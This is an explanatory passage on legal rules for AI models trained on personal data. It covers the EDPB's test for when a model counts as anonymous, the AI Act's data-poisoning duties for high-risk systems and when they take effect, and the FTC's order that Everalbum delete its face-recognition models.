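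The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The opinion lists resistance to membership inference and to attempts to reconstruct training data as relevant evidence, but it sets no pass mark. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase some or all of the data, or the model itself.

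Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. It also requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, where appropriate. Chatbots are not usually high-risk, but one that a company uses to select job applicants may be. The article leaves measurement methods to be developed and does not define a test for whether poisoning is gone.

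These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms that the company had developed with its users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The order contains no test for leftover influence, and it did not let the company keep a model after unlearning.
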